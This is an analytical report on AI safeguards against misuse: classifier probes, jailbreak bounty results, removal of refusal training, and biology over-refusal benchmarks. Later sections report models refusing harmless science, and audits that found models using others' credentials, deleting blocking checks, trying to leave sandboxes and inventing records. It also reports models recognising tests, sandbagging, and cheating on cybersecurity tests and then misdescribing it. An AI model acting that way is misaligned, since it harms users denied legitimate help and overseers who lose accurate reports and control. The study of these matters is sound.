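Each classifier in the 2025 system processed only one side of the conversation, which turned out to be a weakness. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier" that evaluates the answer together with the prompt. This took 50% more compute, so they screened conversations first with a check that used less compute and sent only the suspicious ones to the exchange classifier.

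In the final version the cheap check is a linear probe, which reuses the internal activity that the protected model produces anyway. At each token it computes

$$p_t = \sigma(w^\top \psi_t + b)$$

where $\psi_t$ is the model's activity at that token, $w$ and $b$ are learned numbers, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. For a model like Gemma 3 27B, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate four-billion-parameter classifier.

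Training the probe raises a difficulty, because each label covers a whole conversation and many harmful conversations begin harmlessly. Simple training would teach the probe to distrust the harmless openings. Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens and weighted the loss at each position by

$$w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_{s}\exp(\bar z_s/\tau)}$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score and $\tau$ sets how sharply the weights differ. The positions that look most harmful dominate the training, and the probe pays almost no penalty for treating a harmless opening as harmless.

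The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, a separate classifier that combines its own score with the probe's. The combined score works better than either score alone because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. Adding a layer improves protection only when its mistakes differ from those of the other layers.

The researchers tested four designs with paid attackers. They counted a weakness as high-risk if one attack produced sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions.

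| Design | Attempts | High-risk weaknesses | Compute, relative to older design | Production requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 695,000 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The new design clearly uses less compute than the older one. If the older design added about 23.7% to inference compute, as Sharma and colleagues reported, the new one adds less than 1%. Filtering a corpus also takes less than 1% of training compute in most published estimates, so compute is no longer a reason to prefer one method over the other.

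The gain in robustness is less certain. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 weaknesses on average, and the chance of finding one or none would be

$$e^{-3.7}(1+3.7) \approx 12\%$$

so the new design's better record could be partly luck. The company also changed the questions and rewards between some rounds. The improvement in refusals is smaller than it looks too. Anthropic compares its 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but its own reconstruction of the older design refused only 0.073%.

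Still, in an estimated 1,736 hours, nobody found an attack that made the final version answer all eight questions with half the detail the unprotected model gave. The paid attackers had not found a universal jailbreak for the simpler two-stage version either, but experts working outside the bounty programme did, using automated tools and substantial effort. A bounty programme provides evidence of how safeguards perform against capable amateurs and some professionals, but much weaker evidence of how they perform against a well-funded team.

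### What outside testers found

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released between 2022 and October 2025. The institute bypassed the safeguards of every system it tested. According to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over successive model generations.

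Several hours of expert work is not much for a determined attacker, but a developer who notices the attack can make the attacker start again.

Safeguards performed worse in a July 2026 Wall Street Journal investigation, summarised by Digital Trends, in which researchers at Cisco got potentially dangerous answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five conversational turns. Getting such answers is easier than achieving Anthropic's universal jailbreak, so the two results can both be right. A single dangerous answer may not help much with a weapon that takes dozens of steps to make.

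In October 2026, The National reported that Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit, had put 627 requests that a terrorist might make to 134 models. All but two models gave useful help, and 81 gave at least one complete answer. If a single useful answer was enough to fail, as the count suggests, the test was extremely strict. A model that refused each request with an independent probability of 99% would get through all 627 with a probability of only

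$$0.99^{627} \approx 0.2\%$$

Deutscher Präventionstag's *Extremist exploitation of AI is no longer hypothetical* (2026) reports a pilot in which around a third of responses from 27 leading models gave a would-be attacker usable help.

The October test also showed that refusals depend on the user's stated purpose. Users who said they meant to commit an atrocity got a usable answer in just under 2% of cases, but the rate was almost nine times higher for another stated purpose. Safeguards that depend on what users say about themselves can't be very robust, since anyone can lie. A data filter avoids this weakness because it works the same way whatever the user says.

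### The cost in refused science

A refusal rate of 0.05% is one request in 2,000, but refusals are not spread evenly across subjects. If biology and chemistry research made up 1% of traffic and received all the refusals, the classifiers would refuse 5% of those research requests. Data filtering has the same problem of affecting some subjects more than others.

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, built a test that measures both kinds of error. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, had 15 specialists write 542 biology prompts in three tiers of risk:

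- 249 on the narrow topics most relevant to a catastrophe, which models should refuse
- 149 on legitimate research with a serious potential for misuse, which models should answer only for verified scientists
- 144 on harmless biology, including safe questions about sensitive topics, which models should answer for everyone

Each of 52 models received every question ten times. The models refused between 5.6% (DeepSeek-V3.1) and 96.4% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) of risky prompts. The strictest models also refused the largest number of harmless questions, nearly all of them close to the boundary between harmless and risky. Sonnet 4.6 answered 76.3% of the harmless set, while most models answered over 98%.

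A single theme, which the researchers do not name, accounted for over 40% of the risky prompts that the four strictest models answered. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of the 398 risky prompts in at least some of its attempts, so one company's strict policy protects rather little while a permissive model of similar ability is available. The prompts were plain requests without jailbreaks, and nobody checked whether the answers were correct or useful. Marshall and colleagues also cite a randomised trial of mid-2025 models that found no statistically significant overall benefit for novices doing laboratory work.

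Refusals also changed after release. When the researchers repeated the test on four models in July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of risky prompts had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%, with hardly any change on harmless ones, while GPT-5.5's refusals of risky prompts had fallen from 67.2% to 52.3%. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), published in November, reported further changes. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the harmless prompts on 29 October and 56.7% a week later, while still refusing about 99% of the risky ones. The refusal rate of xAI's Grok 4.7 fell from 88.5% in early October to about 80%.

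*RefusalBench* (2026), another test of biology refusals, warns that the refusal rate alone ranks models misleadingly, and that developers' claims to refuse less harmless science rest on no shared evidence. It uses an index called Youden's $J$, which for BioTIER would be

$$J = r + p - 1$$

where $r$ is the share of risky prompts refused and $p$ the share of harmless prompts answered. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0.

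| Model | Risky prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7, early October | 88.5% | 97–99% | about 0.87 |
| Grok 4.7, early November | about 80% | 97–99% | about 0.78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | 76.3% | 0.73 |
| Beam | 64.6% | 97.2% | 0.62 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 5 November | about 99% | 56.7% | 0.56 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 47.1% | 98–100% | about 0.46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 29 October | about 99% | 37.3% | 0.36 |

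The figures for Beam, Reflection's open-weight model, come from the company's own *Beam Model Technical Report*. Beam does slightly better than Opus 5.5 on this index, but the index gives equal weight to answering risky prompts and refusing legitimate ones. Opus 5.5 answered about four of the 398 risky prompts and Grok 4.7 about 80 in November. Anyone who thinks answering a risky prompt is far worse than refusing a legitimate one will prefer Opus 5.5.

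Safeguards can still frustrate users by blocking legitimate questions. In *Asking open models about molecular biology*, Constantinides and Quick (2026) asked several models how saponin, a soap-like compound, helps laboratories remove human DNA from patient samples. Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while its predecessor, Opus 5, and four open-weight models all answered. Quick, an expert on the subject, gave higher marks to the best open-weight answers. The evidence is anecdotal, since it comes from one question and one marker.

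In more serious cases, safeguards have hindered people responding to emergencies. Digital Trends reports that Claude's restrictions interfered with researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control during a hantavirus outbreak. Hugging Face ran into the guardrails of American models while analysing a July 2026 attack on it by OpenAI's agents. It turned to GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

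On present evidence, classifiers at their strictest do more harm to scientists' work than the filter in *Deep Ignorance* did to its models' scores on general tests. These effects are hard to compare because nobody has given BioTIER's harmless questions to both a filtered model and an unfiltered one. A classifier's effects are much easier to reverse than a pretraining filter's. Anthropic cut Opus 5.5's refusals of harmless questions by nearly a third in a week.

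The same flexibility makes classifiers a poor basis for lasting safety assurances. A regulator who relied on GPT-5.5's May score would have been wrong by July, whereas a data filter's effect on a given set of weights stays the same until someone retrains them.

### Models stripped of their safeguards

People now routinely remove the refusal training from open-weight models. The Financial Times investigated this in May 2026, in an article reprinted by The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. The maker of one removal tool told the Financial Times that people had used it to create more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total. These figures are his own, and the download count doesn't show how many people used the models. But the reporters also used the tool themselves to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3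 in under ten minutes, without special hardware. Google described such removal as a known challenge for all open models.

All 13 stripped models that Tech Against Terrorism tested in October failed. In the July pilot, stripped models had complied with almost every request. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point responded to the pilot by questioning whether a model with dangerous hidden capabilities and weak guardrails should be released at all.

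RAND reached a similar result with several highly capable open-weight models. Steph Guerra, who leads its work on AI and biotechnology, said in an October interview that removing the safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost". She cautioned that getting information from a model is one small step towards an attack. An attacker still has to obtain materials, then build, test and release the agent.

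Data filtering has its clearest advantage here, because stripping a model's safeguards can't supply knowledge that a filter kept out. Even for a small model, finding suitable data and retraining to add that knowledge is harder than stripping the safeguards, which takes ten minutes with a free tool. Tech Against Terrorism recommends that developers filter hazardous knowledge and known terrorist content out of their training data. It also recommends that they test how hard each model's safeguards are to strip before release and publish the result.

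Kawin Ethayarajh, a researcher at the University of Chicago, told the Financial Times that filtering might leave models "naive" and unable to detect malicious use. That is possible, but Rathi and Radford's token-filtered models learned to refuse questions about the filtered subject more readily than an unfiltered model did. The concern hardly matters for a model stripped of its refusal training, which would not refuse even if it detected misuse.

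Few developers measure any of this before they publish a model. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposed four standards for evaluating open models and reviewed 37 model families released from 2025 to April 2026. One family met all four standards, and most met none. A House of Commons select committee also heard evidence on the difficulty of recalling a published model before calling for new legislation, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

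### What audits can find

Audits can find problems that nobody thought to filter for. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes the account OpenAI gave of its methods on 3 December 2026. The company combines fixed tests, monitoring of models in training and use, and AI agents that use a large computing budget to search for bad behaviour.

Those agents found models using other people's credentials to finish a task, deleting checks that blocked them, trying to leave an isolated environment to recover lost data, and inventing records without telling the user. A screen for weapons papers or planted text is not designed to find the causes of such behaviour.

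As RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* notes, the results depend on the auditors' access and resources and do not show how often models behave this way in ordinary use. A clean result by itself is also weak evidence that a model has no flaws. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, points to a recent exercise in which auditors failed to identify a model that researchers had deliberately given a flaw. The audits of models with planted backdoors mostly failed as well.

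### Models that recognise a test

A behavioural test is most useful when the model cannot distinguish it from real use. In 2025, researchers from MATS and Apollo Research measured how well models make this distinction, using 1,000 transcripts, half from tests and half from real use. According to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, where guessing would give 0.5. On transcripts of models using tools, it scored 0.95, close to the human reviewers' 0.996. The models also labelled transcripts as tests too often.

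OpenAI wrote in its December statement that models get better at recognizing tests with each generation, so a test that seemed realistic to one model may look artificial to the next. Even when a simulation is built from real conversations, inconsistent replies from its tools can reveal that it is a test. The company warned that it might therefore overestimate or underestimate how often a model will misbehave.

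In November, two OpenAI researchers, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, published a study comparing six models on a test of whether they respect warnings with similar situations in anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Every model did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models' written reasoning mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. This is the reverse of the feared pattern, in which models behave better when they notice a test.

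The models' behaviour depended on what they guessed the test was for. Models that correctly guessed it was about respecting warnings respected them 61.3% of the time. Those that thought it was about resisting malicious instructions respected the warnings 22.8% of the time, presumably because they took them for a trick. The tests were only approximately matched to real cases, and six models is a small sample, but the result is a problem for anyone who relies on such tests. A developer can't assume that a model's true behaviour is a bit worse than its measured behaviour, because the error can go either way.

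Anthropic has similar doubts about its own models. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the company acknowledges in its 2026 Risk Report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers can detect. A model could then "sandbag", deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous ability. Both companies are making their tests more realistic, though Anthropic does not expect this to be enough.

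Sandbagging is also a problem for data filtering. A low score on a test of weapons knowledge is evidence of an effective filter only if the model performed as well as it could, and a frontier model that deliberately underperformed would score much like one that lacked the knowledge. The small models in the published filtering experiments are unlikely to have sandbagged, so this problem does not undermine those results, but it would make the same experiment harder to interpret with a frontier model.

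Monitoring a model during use avoids some of the artificiality, but it may get harder too. AISI gave five frontier models a set of cybersecurity tests, and all five took shortcuts that the rules forbade. When the models were asked afterwards whether they had cheated, their answers described this behaviour as wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The Decoder reports AISI's warning that more capable models could cheat in ways that are harder to detect and more harmful. The institute had published a study in May 2026 of how oversight might degrade as models improve. Infobae reports that by December it was warning British lawmakers that the ability to supervise these systems was advancing too slowly.

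### The four safeguards against the four threats

The table compares data filtering with the alternatives. The first safeguard column covers all the data-level measures relevant to each threat, including screening for poisoned data and adding examples of good behaviour. Some entries on poisoning and on the model's own behaviour are inferences from how a safeguard works, because there are few direct tests.

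| Threat | Data filtering and related measures | Refusal training | Classifiers | Evaluation and audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User of a hosted model | A useful backstop, but the user or a search tool can supply the missing documents | Stops many plain requests, but only 14% of jailbreaks in Anthropic's test | Strongest protection: over 95% of jailbreaks in the same test, though experts still get through and scientists lose some harmless answers | Find weaknesses that the developer can then fix |
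| Someone who holds the weights | Survives stripping, but further training can restore the knowledge cheaply if the data is available | Removable in minutes | None, because the attacker need not run them | Useful only before release, or to decide against it |
| Someone who plants training data | Screening stops crude attacks and misses subtle ones | Unclear whether it removes a backdoor | Might block a planted behaviour that produces forbidden content, but no other kind | Noticed constant preferences, mostly missed backdoors |
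| The model itself | Removing bad examples does little; adding good ones helps in some tests | Aimed at users' requests, not at the model's own conduct | Current versions target weapons, though developers could write rules for other behaviour | The main way to discover a problem, but less reliable as models learn to recognise tests |
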